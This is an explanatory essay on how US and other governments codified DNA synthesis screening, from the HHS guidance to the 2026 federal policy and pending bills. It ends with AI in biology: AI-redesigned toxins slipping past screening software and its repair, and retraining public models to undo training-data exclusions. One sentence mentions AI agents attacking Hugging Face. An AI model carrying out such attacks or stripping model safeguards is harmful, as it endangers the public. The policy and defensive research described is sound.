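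HHS resumed work on 26 August 2020, when it published 25 questions for public comment. It released a draft 20 months later, in April 2022, and the final text about 18 months after that. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, ASPR had promised the final version for late 2022 or early 2023, so HHS missed its own schedule by at least six months.

The active work therefore took a little over three years, roughly a quarter of the time between the two versions. Some of it was hard. For instance, commenters wanted the government to publish a list of sequences of concern, but they also pointed out that such a list would be difficult to compile and keep current, and some later warned that publishing one could help an attacker. Such problems cannot explain the years before 2018, when nobody was working on the text.

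The next document, the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came much faster. OSTP released it on 29 April 2024, six months after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. The order had named a responsible office and required the funding agencies to act on the framework.

HHS had finished the technical content only weeks before the order, which makes the speed less impressive. OSTP described its framework as building on that guidance, and most of the rules on customers and record-keeping carried over. The six months went into turning finished recommendations into a funding condition. Researchers then had until 26 April 2025 to comply, so the president's order was not due to affect purchases until about a year and a half after it was issued. The next administration ordered a replacement framework in May 2025.

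Even so, these dates suggest that a government can codify a private practice in less than a year if the practice is already well described and a senior official asks for it. HHS did so between its draft guidance in 2009 and its final guidance in 2010, and OSTP did so in 2024. Most of the delay occurred because no one had decided to act.

### What the 2024 framework required

To sell to federally funded researchers, a provider had to do six things, which EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) lists:

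- attest publicly that it follows the framework
- screen orders for sequences of concern
- screen customers, and confirm the legitimacy of anyone ordering such a sequence
- report illegitimate orders
- keep records of orders
- protect its computer systems and data

The same conditions applied to benchtop synthesizers and the companies that make them. The framework's definition of providers also included university core facilities, contract research organizations and "cloud labs", which run experiments remotely for clients.

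The framework set its technical requirements in two steps. Until 13 October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, providers would only have to look for stretches of 200 nucleotides whose best match was a federally regulated pathogen or toxin, which was close to the 2010 standard. From that date, the window would shrink to 50 nucleotides. Providers would also have to detect when one customer's short orders could add up to a dangerous sequence, and "make efforts" to catch dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms. Makers of benchtop machines would have to build screening into the equipment. All the requirements that went beyond established industry practice were therefore due more than two years after publication, and the framework did not last that long.

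OSTP revised the text in September 2024. The April version's definition of a sequence of concern covered anything found only in a regulated agent, including genes that do nothing harmful. Epstein and colleagues write that the September version limited the definition to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity, which they call a significant break with more than a decade of American screening policy. OSTP presented the change as a clarification. It said that genes found only in a regulated agent still counted as sequences of concern, but that a provider could treat those with no known risk as "exempted sequences" and skip the check on the customer's legitimacy.

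The two descriptions differ more in wording than in effect. A bacterium that causes a deadly disease shares most of the genes for its basic functions with harmless relatives, and checking every customer who orders one of those genes wastes time. A gene of unknown function from a regulated pathogen is a harder case. The April text required a provider to investigate the buyer, while the September text apparently allowed the order through, since such a gene poses no *known* risk. But the September text also made clear that providers should assess the identity of every customer, including those whose orders raise no alarm.

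OSTP also tightened self-attestation in September by requiring someone with authority to sign the statement, give a point of contact and renew it by 1 January each year. EBRC adds that a provider that stopped complying had to tell its customers within three days. None of these requirements tested the screening itself. EBRC ran seven workshops with the industry in 2024 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It reported that providers had no way to measure how well their own systems performed, which meant an executive could sign in good faith without knowing whether the software worked.

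The private standard was a little stronger in this respect. A company has to demonstrate that it can screen before it may join the IGSC, although EBRC noted in 2022 that the consortium does not require retesting afterwards. The government adopted the companies' rules without this entry test, but it intended to add checks later. The president's order had assigned the specifications and methods for judging compliance to NIST, and stress tests to the Department of Homeland Security. NIST had drafted a guide for providers and developed a set of test sequences, but Epstein and colleagues report that neither agency had produced what the order required when President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

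### What the nonprofits added

In a report published by the nonprofit J. Craig Venter Institute in October 2015, Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman found that companies widely followed the HHS guidance although it was voluntary. Federally funded researchers made up a very large share of American customers for double-stranded DNA. Epstein and colleagues quote Carter and Friedman's argument that requiring these researchers to buy from companies that screened "would create a strong incentive for companies to comply".

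The 2024 framework works exactly this way. The idea predates the report. In 2006, the government's own advisory board recommended tying research money to compliant vendors. The report added an explanation of why the condition would work, at a time when the federal government had stopped pursuing the subject. Officials discussed the findings with the institute's representatives but took no concerted action on the guidance for about three years.

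A different line of nonprofit work began in 2020, when NTI and the World Economic Forum's working group proposed the Common Mechanism and an international body to look after it. According to Wheeler and colleagues, NTI assembled a technical consortium later that year, which guided the software's design until 2023, and IBBIS took over the software in February 2024. It was still in beta testing when their paper appeared in June 2024.

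Nonprofits were not obviously quicker than the government at this stage either. NTI's project took about as long to get from a proposal to a test version as HHS took to get from its 25 questions to a final text. The comparison is rough because NTI's project was writing software that companies could run, while HHS was writing advice, and the consortium was also trying to win the trust of experts on four continents.

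The Common Mechanism screens an order in three steps. It first compares the order with a database of sequences known to cause harm, using statistical models that can recognize variants as well as exact copies. It then finds the organism with the most closely matching DNA or protein and checks whether that organism is on a control list. If the organism is regulated and is not a virus, the software checks whether the gene has a known harmless function, in which case the order can pass. If a gene is not known to be either harmful or harmless, the software leaves the decision to the provider.

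Several of these choices came from the government. Wheeler and colleagues say their best-match step follows the HHS guidance, and they adopt its 50-nucleotide window. They define danger more cautiously than HHS, flagging only sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, on which countries already broadly agree.

There is little sign that OSTP borrowed from the private groups' work. Its announcement credits the HHS guidance and mentions no nonprofit, and none of the published histories traces a passage of the framework to NTI, IBBIS or the Venter Institute. The baseline paper came out almost two months after the April text, so it could not have been a source, although officials may have known of the project from its many public briefings.

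The September revision's exemption for harmless genes closely resembles the third step of the Common Mechanism. Epstein and colleagues attribute the change to comments from people in the field, and the article they cite for this lists an N. Wheeler among its authors, presumably the Nicole Wheeler who led the baseline paper. So someone close to the nonprofit project probably argued for the change. The idea also had an older source in export-control law, which has long covered only those genes from listed pathogens that could add to the pathogens' ability to cause disease. The evidence suggests that the project influenced one clause, but it does not show that OSTP used anyone's wording.

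Outside groups did more to make the framework usable once it existed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published a list of the providers that had attested, so that a university purchasing office could see which ones it was allowed to buy from. EBRC's workshops informed NIST's draft guide, and IGSC members also advised on it. An IGSC working group published a plan in 2024 for a common set of test sequences and then became a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. Two years later it had not issued a test set, so this part of the private effort was no faster than NIST's.

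### California, an international standard and Britain

California acted 20 months before the White House, with Assembly Bill 1963, signed on 26 August 2022. The law required the California State University system to write purchasing guidance for synthetic genes and the machines that make them, and asked the University of California to do the same. The universities were to buy only from providers with safeguards against misuse, and to consider adopting the IGSC's screening criteria. According to Mehta and Hopkins, the University of California issued its memo eight months later, in April 2023.

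This statute, which came almost thirteen years after the first protocol, cites the IGSC's criteria by name and is the most direct codification of the private standard in the United States. Its force is modest because it applies to universities' purchasing guidance, and they are asked only to "consider" the criteria. A tougher Maryland bill in 2021 would have required the state to certify DNA providers and fine uncertified ones up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council objected that the subject needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws, and the bill was withdrawn within two months. Epstein and colleagues see the Venter Institute's 2015 recommendation reflected in both bills, which makes the report's influence clearer in the states than in Washington.

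In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO 20688-2, a standard for synthesized genes. Most of it deals with manufacturing quality, but its contents page lists a clause on the DNA sequence screening mechanism (ISO, 2024). *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* calls it the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening DNA orders, and notes that no country has to adopt it. The standard applies only to double-stranded DNA, but its screening window is 50 base pairs, and it covers sequences with harmful functions whether or not they come from a listed pathogen. On both points it was stricter in 2024 than the White House framework was before October 2026. NIST led the American delegation to the working group, so the standard is partly a government achievement, and Epstein and colleagues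 see it as carrying the intent of the American policies into the international market.

Britain published its own voluntary guidance on 8 October 2024, fifteen years after the IGSC protocol. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets expectations for everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA and RNA, or the benchtop machines that make them. It most closely resembles the 2023 HHS guidance. Its own features include that providers should ask repeat customers to update their details every 18 months, and that users have to carry out a risk assessment for any sequence that British law could treat as a harmful substance. It recommends keeping records for at least three years, the American government's figure, rather than the companies' eight. Mehta and Hopkins point out that Britain attached no enforcement mechanism comparable to the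 American funding condition, which leaves its providers in about the same position as American providers in 2010.

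## What happened when screening became a government requirement?

The American funding condition, which had no British equivalent, was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. It would apply to research funded by agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025). On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They took 18 months, publishing the new policy on 5 November 2026. It will come into full force in October 2027, four years after President Biden first ordered agencies to act.

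### A requirement in limbo

Trump's order still called on agencies to make screening compliance a condition of their funding, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explained to researchers. It went further than the framework by asking for enforcement and for steps to include buyers without federal money. The order did not explicitly rescind the framework, which stayed online. ASPR's web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, gained a notice that agencies would revise or replace the framework.

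But the framework rested on Biden's order on AI, which Trump had withdrawn in January. Mehta and Hopkins write that this withdrawal called the framework's standing into question, and close observers disagreed about whether it still applied. Epstein and colleagues write that the May order "countermanded" the funding requirements. The newsletter ChinaTalk also treats the framework as no longer in force in *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Yet as late as October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, by the lawyer Ram (2026), warned companies that the framework's next step would take effect on schedule on 13 October.

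The order doesn't settle the matter, because it kept the principle of a funding condition but called for a new text. A cautious university could keep buying from providers that had attested, which was safe on either reading. Providers had a harder choice, because preparing for the October 2026 step, the demanding part of the framework with its 50-nucleotide window, meant spending money on rules that the government had already promised to change. Ram describes the step as a move from catching sequences that resemble something on a government list to catching those that are dangerous because of what they do, though the framework called only for "efforts" in that direction. Eleven days before the deadline, officials had not issued the guidance they had promised on how to do this. The replacement policy came out 23 days after the deadline.

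Providers also had no official standard or test for their screening software. The framework let them use any commercial, open-source or in-house software and directed them to apply NIST's standards "where available", according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But neither the NIST standards nor the Homeland Security stress tests were ready when Trump withdrew Biden's order in January 2025. A provider could therefore comply fully while using software that no outsider had tested.

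At least some providers carried on as before. Blue Heron, which began screening after the 2001 attacks and is now part of Eurofins Genomics, still had an attestation on its website in July 2026. There, the company describes the IGSC's guidelines as designed to comply with Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, which Trump had withdrawn 18 months earlier. The same order is the stated legal basis for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*.

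This is weak evidence of what the requirement achieved, because Blue Heron had screened for about two decades without one. Companies that started or improved screening solely to keep federally funded customers would be better evidence. One German provider, for example, bought a premium tool for that reason. None of these accounts shows whether such companies cut back once the requirement was in doubt.

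The delay also qualifies the earlier evidence that a government can codify a private practice within a year if a senior official asks. This time it took 18 months, even though the president asked and set a deadline. One likely reason is that HHS in 2010 and the White House in 2024 mostly wrote down existing practices and recommendations, whereas Trump's order called for enforcement, which still had to be designed.

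Neglect probably contributed to the delay too. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to staff and budgets stalled important biosecurity work at HHS. According to ChinaTalk, biosecurity largely dropped off the administration's agenda until 2026, when events such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made the risks of advanced AI look less theoretical. The same executive order also called for a policy on high-risk research, such as experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and that policy was delayed as well. The law firm Jones Day (2026) dates it to 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

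### What the 2026 policy requires

The new document is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. According to NTI, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The legal duty therefore falls on the buyer, as it did in 2024.

The main change is how a supplier qualifies. Under the 2024 framework, an executive signed a statement. Now the supplier must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a NIST-verified screener (the tool or service that checks the sequence). It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

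NTI's summary gives 50 nucleotides as the minimum length of an order that a supplier has to screen, whereas in the framework it was the length of the stretch that software had to examine within an order. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects that an attacker could get around a minimum order length by ordering many short pieces from different suppliers and joining them together, 王方 reports. This gap matters more now because of new techniques for assembling genomes from short strands, which Monrad and colleagues point to.

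A supplier can add up only the orders it receives. George Church's 2004 proposal addressed this with a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at other vendors. The new policy sends reports of flagged orders to federal authorities. These reports might serve a similar purpose for longer sequences, but not for short pieces, which suppliers don't have to screen and so won't flag.

NIST has most of the technical work. It will write the standards for screening and verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them. It will also "red-team" screeners and suppliers, testing them as an attacker would. An official list and algorithm should make it less likely that two approved screeners disagree about the same order. But commenters had earlier warned HHS that publishing a list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker, so NIST will presumably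 have to decide how much of its list to disclose.

The 2024 framework asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Under the new policy, screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report any concerns they cannot resolve. Epstein and colleagues note that a company's relationship with its customers can make it hard to go to law enforcement. Direct reporting by screeners leaves less of that decision to the supplier. The FBI will probably receive many reports about legitimate research, which accounted for nearly all of Blue Heron's flagged orders in the 2000s. NIST will standardize the timelines and procedures for reporting, and how well reporting works will depend largely on those standards.

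The rules for benchtop synthesizers are stricter than before. A machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, and it may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that these rules apply only to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks of old ones, so a laboratory that already owns a machine can keep using it without a check. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody anywhere works full-time on securing these machines.

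The penalties are the clearest break with the past. The policy makes compliance a factor in whether the government pays out a grant, so violations can fall under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. The act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so a member of a laboratory could sue over a violation that no inspector had noticed. A violator also risks up to five years without federal funding, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to monitor what their laboratories buy. Esvelt expects this monitoring to create a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers.

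These penalties mostly threaten buyers, since a supplier that takes no federal money has no grant to lose. Its main risk is presumably losing its certification, along with the customers who need a certified supplier.

### Whether NIST can be ready by October 2027

The policy phases in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he warns that NIST has to do a lot in a short time and that its funding is uncertain. NTI quotes the policy's caveat that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

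NIST's record gives some reason for doubt. It had almost 15 months after Biden's October 2023 order to produce specifications for judging compliance, and it did not finish them. But it already has a draft guide and a set of test sequences, and Mehta and Hopkins think reliable ways to measure screening are now emerging.

A late start by NIST would do more harm under this policy than it did under the last one, because providers could attest to the 2024 framework before any NIST standard existed but cannot use a verified screener until NIST has verified one. Shortly before the policy came out, Mehta and Hopkins warned that requiring third-party screening too quickly could constrict the market, and that a mandate without proven ways to test screening could lead to compliance only on paper. If NIST has approved only a few screeners by October 2027, officials may have to choose between postponing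 the rule and leaving federally funded researchers with few suppliers.

### Who is outside the policy, and how long it may last

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Trump's order had called for action on buyers without federal money, and the policy responds by stating that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI calls this an aspiration because it comes with no enforcement mechanism or implementation details.

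It is hard to say how much of the market this leaves out. Carter and Friedman reported in 2015 that federally funded researchers made up a very large share of American customers. Mehta and Hopkins write that most purchases today come from drug companies, universities, and contract research and manufacturing firms. Many drug companies pay for their DNA with their own money. Neither account gives the percentage of orders that federal grants pay for.

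Some suppliers will probably screen everybody, since many already do and running two systems would be awkward. NTI expects that suppliers with both government-funded and private customers may do this, though they don't have to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The companies' own standard is broader than the government's in this respect, because IGSC members have promised to screen every gene order, including those from start-ups that have never applied for a grant.

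Certification may also weaken deterrence. One of Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 is that a bad actor cannot easily identify which providers might let an order through. But researchers need to know which suppliers are certified in order to follow the new policy, and a list of certified suppliers also shows which ones are missing. Uncertified suppliers might still screen their orders, so an attacker could not rely on the list, but it would narrow the search. Sentinel's staff still describe the policy as a big step towards their goals, though they acknowledge that it does not address every open challenge.

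The policy is also easy to undo, because a later president can revise it without Congress. ARI, an American advocacy group, had already warned of "policy whiplash between administrations" in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). It argued that such reversals weaken companies' market incentives to invest in screening, and that Congress should therefore write the requirement into law.

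The events of 2025 and 2026 support ARI on timing more than on direction. A Democratic and a Republican administration both wanted to make screening a condition of federal research money, and the Republican one asked for a tougher version. But the text and the compliance date changed, and those changes alone were disruptive for a provider that had budgeted for the October 2026 step.

A statute would be harder to reverse but could also be harder to update. ARI proposes that Congress also set up a process for revising the technical rules without passing a new law each time. The executive policy has a similar process, with a review at least every four years. That looks slow given that technical advances over six months forced Monrad and colleagues to change their strategy. They say that AI agents in particular may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further fixes. The four-year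 cycle would matter less if NIST updates its list and algorithm between reviews, which it may do.

### The routes to a law

Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on DNA screening in the four years from 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. They reasonably take this as a sign of political momentum, but only the 2024 framework set out requirements for the people who buy and sell DNA. Five of the actions were bills, and Congress has not yet passed a screening law. Several others were strategies, reports or letters.

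The table compares the main proposed statutes. The dates for the Senate bill (S. 3741) and the California bill, and the details of the European proposal, come from Mehta and Hopkins. The other details of the Senate bill come from *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The details of the House bill come from MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 09.04.26* (2026), a trade association's newsletter, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a bill-tracking page. Gammack describes the scope of the California bill.

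| Proposal | Who would have to screen | Duties, checks and penalties | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S. 3741, US Senate | All providers selling to US customers | Mandatory screening, audits and adversarial testing | Introduced 29 January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197, US House | Companies that provide DNA or RNA synthesis | Customer checks, screening against a federal list, reporting and records | Introduced 31 August 2026, then referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee |
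| AB 1864, California | Providers, within the state | Similar to the federal bill | Introduced 11 February 2026 |
| EU Biotech Act | Businesses that sell or make DNA or RNA in the EU | Risk-based audits by member states, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed 16 December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |

The two federal bills are both called the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, and both have sponsors from each party. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate version, and Representatives August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan introduced the House version. ChinaTalk describes the House bill as narrower. The Senate bill also orders a government-wide assessment of biosecurity authorities to help streamline oversight.

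NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills into one that covers every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. The Department of Commerce would write binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including against AI-designed sequences.

NTI is aiming for enactment early in the next Congress, which opens in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Even on that schedule, the rules might not be ready until 2028, more than 18 years after the companies announced their protocol.

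The bills have unusual support from the companies they would regulate. NTI reports that major American DNA makers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, and in June 2026 leaders of AI and DNA companies asked Congress to make screening mandatory. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly designed law could protect large companies from competition, because small companies can less easily afford to comply. They suggest clear, public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a small provider can buy a good screening system instead of building one.

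California's bill, AB 1864, would cover buyers whom the 2026 policy leaves out, at least in that state. Gammack, whose company makes DNA, credits California for acting but wants Congress to act instead, because a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to evade. The Maryland Tech Council raised a similar objection to a Maryland bill in 2021, and that bill failed. Neither Gammack nor Mehta and Hopkins report that AB 1864 has passed. A New York bill from January 2025 would also require screening.

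Unlike the American policy, the European proposal would punish sellers. They would face fines based on global revenue, which they couldn't avoid by giving up publicly funded customers. Audits would also let authorities find violations before a dangerous order arrives. But each member state would enforce the rules itself, and some will probably do so more thoroughly than others.

When screening is part of a broad biotechnology law, disputes over other provisions can also delay it. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening mandatory, but Mehta and Hopkins report that it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The EU could have a statute in 2027 if it keeps to its expected date, while Congress is still considering one.

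### What no private coalition had supplied

Much of the 2026 policy existed in private practice first, including the eight-year records and the reporting of suspicious orders to the FBI.

No coalition had set up ongoing outside tests that a company could fail. The IGSC tests companies only when they join, and its 2009 protocol left out the yearly certification that the German association had planned. A coalition of sellers also could not impose duties on buyers. A company can refuse an order, but it cannot stop the customer from trying another company. Under the new policy, federally funded researchers break a condition of their grants if they turn to a company that lacks certification. Private groups had no penalty comparable to a fraud case or five years without federal funding, and they could not require every manufacturer that sells to federal grantees to build a lock into its machines.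 The government has now put all of these requirements and penalties in writing, but they will not be fully in force before October 2027.

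## Are private groups also setting the norms for AI models used in biology?

Private groups have often moved first on AI in biology too, but their results have varied with the kind of software. When Microsoft researchers found that AI could help dangerous sequences get past DNA screening, companies and nonprofits repaired the screening tools in about ten months. The largest AI companies set their own limits for biological risk in 2023, and a little over two years later European and Californian law required similar safety plans. But very few biological AI models (those trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes) have any safeguards, and nobody has yet made their developers add them.

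### Repairing the screening software

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available AI tools to redesign a known toxin on a computer and found that the screening software at DNA providers let the new versions through. Microsoft's own account, *The Paraphrase Project*, names two providers that helped with this test, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that four helped.

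The US government heard about the flaw almost at once. The workshop was part of an October 2023 summit at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. The Tech reports that Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, told the researchers there that they probably didn't want to distribute their paper. On Microsoft Research's podcast *Ideas* (2025), Horvitz recalls that a biosecurity lead in the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't know about and so have had no time to fix.

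Microsoft organized the repair, with advice from officials. Horvitz consulted the company's security staff and copied their usual procedure, in which a small emergency team keeps a flaw secret until a fix is ready. The 12 people credited with the project came from Microsoft, the two DNA providers, three makers of screening software (Aclid, Battelle and RTX BBN Technologies), IBBIS and the University of Birmingham. They expanded the test from one toxin to 72 proteins, 62 of them controlled toxins and 10 from viruses. Then they updated the screening tools and tested them again.

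Around July 2024, the team used the IGSC to tell DNA companies worldwide about the flaw and the fix. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chaired the IGSC's board at the time of the podcast, was on the team. The team released a preprint in December 2024, and Science published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) on 2 October 2025.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to still work like the originals. They give no single figure for before the update because the tools differed so much. Wittmann says in the podcast that in some cases the old software flagged barely any of these sequences, while the preprint reports only that not every tool could detect them reliably. Microsoft's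 statements that the sequences went through undetected therefore seem to describe the weakest results.

The 97% is an average across tools, so it can hide a weak one. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the repaired software still missed a small fraction of the variants. The figure also depends on computer predictions, which the researchers used to decide which variants were likely to work.

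It is harder to tell how many companies installed the fix. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the updates as adopted globally but gives no number. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that the IGSC had grown to 34 members by mid-2025. About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. Companies outside the IGSC may have received the update from their screening software suppliers, but no rule required anyone to install it, and none of these accounts describes a check on who did.

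Ten months is still fast for this field. HHS issued its revised guidance in October 2023, the month of the workshop, after three years of work. The comparison favors private groups a little, because a software update needs no public comment period and only a few organizations make the main tools, so a dozen people could reach much of the market. The nearest official equivalent is NIST's testing under the November 2026 policy, which came about 28 months after the fix was released. NIST has yet to put that testing into practice.

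The repair will not last indefinitely. Tessa Alexanian, then at IBBIS, says in the podcast that "the clock is ticking down" as AI design tools improve, and that she expects more disclosures of this kind. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), which grew out of an IGSC working group, is now a permanent group for handling them. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe this as a main task of the SBRC in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*.

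### Who may see the sensitive data

The researchers also had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts, and received contradictory advice. Some wanted everything published so that people could reproduce the work and build better defenses, while others wanted almost nothing released. When the researchers submitted a version that left out sensitive details, the peer reviewers at Science asked for some of those details.

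The authors and IBBIS then devised a compromise. A researcher who wants the withheld material applies to IBBIS and states their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a non-disclosure clause. The scheme divides the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. IBBIS can release it more widely if the risk declines, and another organization can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

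Science accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes it was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for this purpose. The tiers also let the authors publish more than they otherwise might have. Alexanian says they put much of the information missing from the preprint into the final paper, after asking whether releasing each item would make harm any easier.

IBBIS can enforce this rule because it holds the data and can refuse an applicant. Most private norms in this field lack that kind of control. But once IBBIS hands over the material, it relies on the recipient to keep a promise. The AI tools used in the study were also already public, so the scheme can slow down someone with bad intentions but cannot keep the underlying capability from them.

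### Who wrote the shared tests?

A screening tool is easier to repair when people agree on what it should catch. NIST and private groups worked on this together, and each can claim to have led part of the work.

In February 2024, NIST announced a joint project with EBRC to develop safety tools for synthetic biology. Mehta and Hopkins list the announcement as a federal action. NIST then built a test set of 999 short pieces of DNA, about half from regulated pathogens and half harmless. It sent the set, without the answers, to four developers of screening software and ran two more tools itself. Laird and colleagues report that every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous pieces and classified at least 97% of all the pieces correctly.

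NIST had deliberately chosen clear cases, so these high scores are less impressive than they look. The test can show that a provider meets a basic standard, which nobody had been able to measure before, but not how a tool would handle a hard case.

The SBRC took on the harder cases. After about two years without a published test set, it released its first full version in June 2026, with about 1.1 million sequences. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) describe building it by running every sequence through four screening tools and recording where the tools agreed. The tools gave a clear result for 80.5% of all the sequences, but for only 52.8% of those from regulated pathogens and toxins. Most of the rest were genes that scientists don't understand well enough to judge. The tools gave contradictory results for 4.4% of the whole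 set.

Consortium members then wrote criteria for deciding which sequences to flag. They followed the "rough consensus" method used by the engineers who write internet standards, in which a proposal passes once no serious technical objections remain. The criteria cut the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% for controlled viruses and by 10.7% overall. They cover viruses that could cause a human pandemic, controlled toxins and some kinds of harmless genes, but not yet the most dangerous bacteria.

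NIST had a working test a year before the SBRC, but the SBRC went much further towards a shared definition. Eight people, including Alexanian and Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, co-wrote the preprint on the Microsoft repair, the NIST study and the SBRC paper, so the two efforts should not be treated as rivals. The SBRC has more than 30 member organizations, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for large AI companies, according to Manifund's fundraising page *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium*.

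The overlap helps explain why the work is consistent, but it also means that the people who make the tools help decide what counts as a correct answer. Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that the four tools have no inherent authority and that agreement among them doesn't prove they are right. A government agency with no product to sell could provide an independent check, and the 2026 policy puts NIST in charge of the official list.

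EBRC had asked for government involvement well before that policy. Its *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) recommended that from January 2026 federally funded researchers should buy only from providers that had passed an outside test of their sequence screening. For customer checks, record-keeping and reports to the police, it recommended that providers only declare their compliance, because nobody had worked out how to measure these things. It noted, for example, that providers interpreted the duty to report suspicious orders very differently. EBRC, a private group, wanted the state to enforce sequence screening, the one part that was ready, and to pay for developing the rest.

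### What protein designers promised in 2024

The October 2023 summit also led to a set of rules for the scientists who build the models. In March 2024, a group of protein designers published *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design*. More than 90 scientists had signed it by the time it came out. Among other things, they promised to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that follow industry-standard screening practices.

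The scientists signed as individuals, and no organization checks whether they keep their commitments. If a signer bought DNA from a provider that did not screen orders and someone noticed, the only penalty would be embarrassment.

The buying pledge came only about seven weeks before the White House framework of April 2024, which imposed much the same duty on federally funded researchers. The idea dated back to the federal advisory board's 2006 report. Many signers presumably worked at American universities with federal grants, so the government was about to require what they had promised.

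Their promises about the AI models themselves were vaguer than the buying pledge, which was specific enough to follow. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, observe that many developers have committed to addressing the risks of their tools but have had few resources to help them decide which tools are risky or what to do about the risks. Developers will find it hard to keep a promise to reduce risk if they have no way to recognize it.

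The pledge had some value in forming a community. Alexanian recalls that signers she spoke to in January 2025 were excited by the Microsoft study because it contained real data, unlike many earlier papers they had read on AI and biosecurity. People who had already agreed in principle may have been easier to persuade of a particular danger.

### Leaving out data and controlling access

Some developers have tried to make their models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The best-known case is Evo 2, a model that can write long stretches of DNA. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, released it with partners in February 2025. No law required the developers to exclude the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, but Chan and colleagues report that they did.

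Another team later partly reversed the exclusion by training the public model further on the missing kind of data. The retrained model was only modestly able to recognize worrying variants of the COVID-19 virus, but Chan and colleagues conclude that leaving out data is not enough alone. Other researchers found a similar weakness in ESM3, a protein model whose developers had also removed sensitive sequences.

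Both cases depend on whether outsiders can obtain the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't take the copy back.

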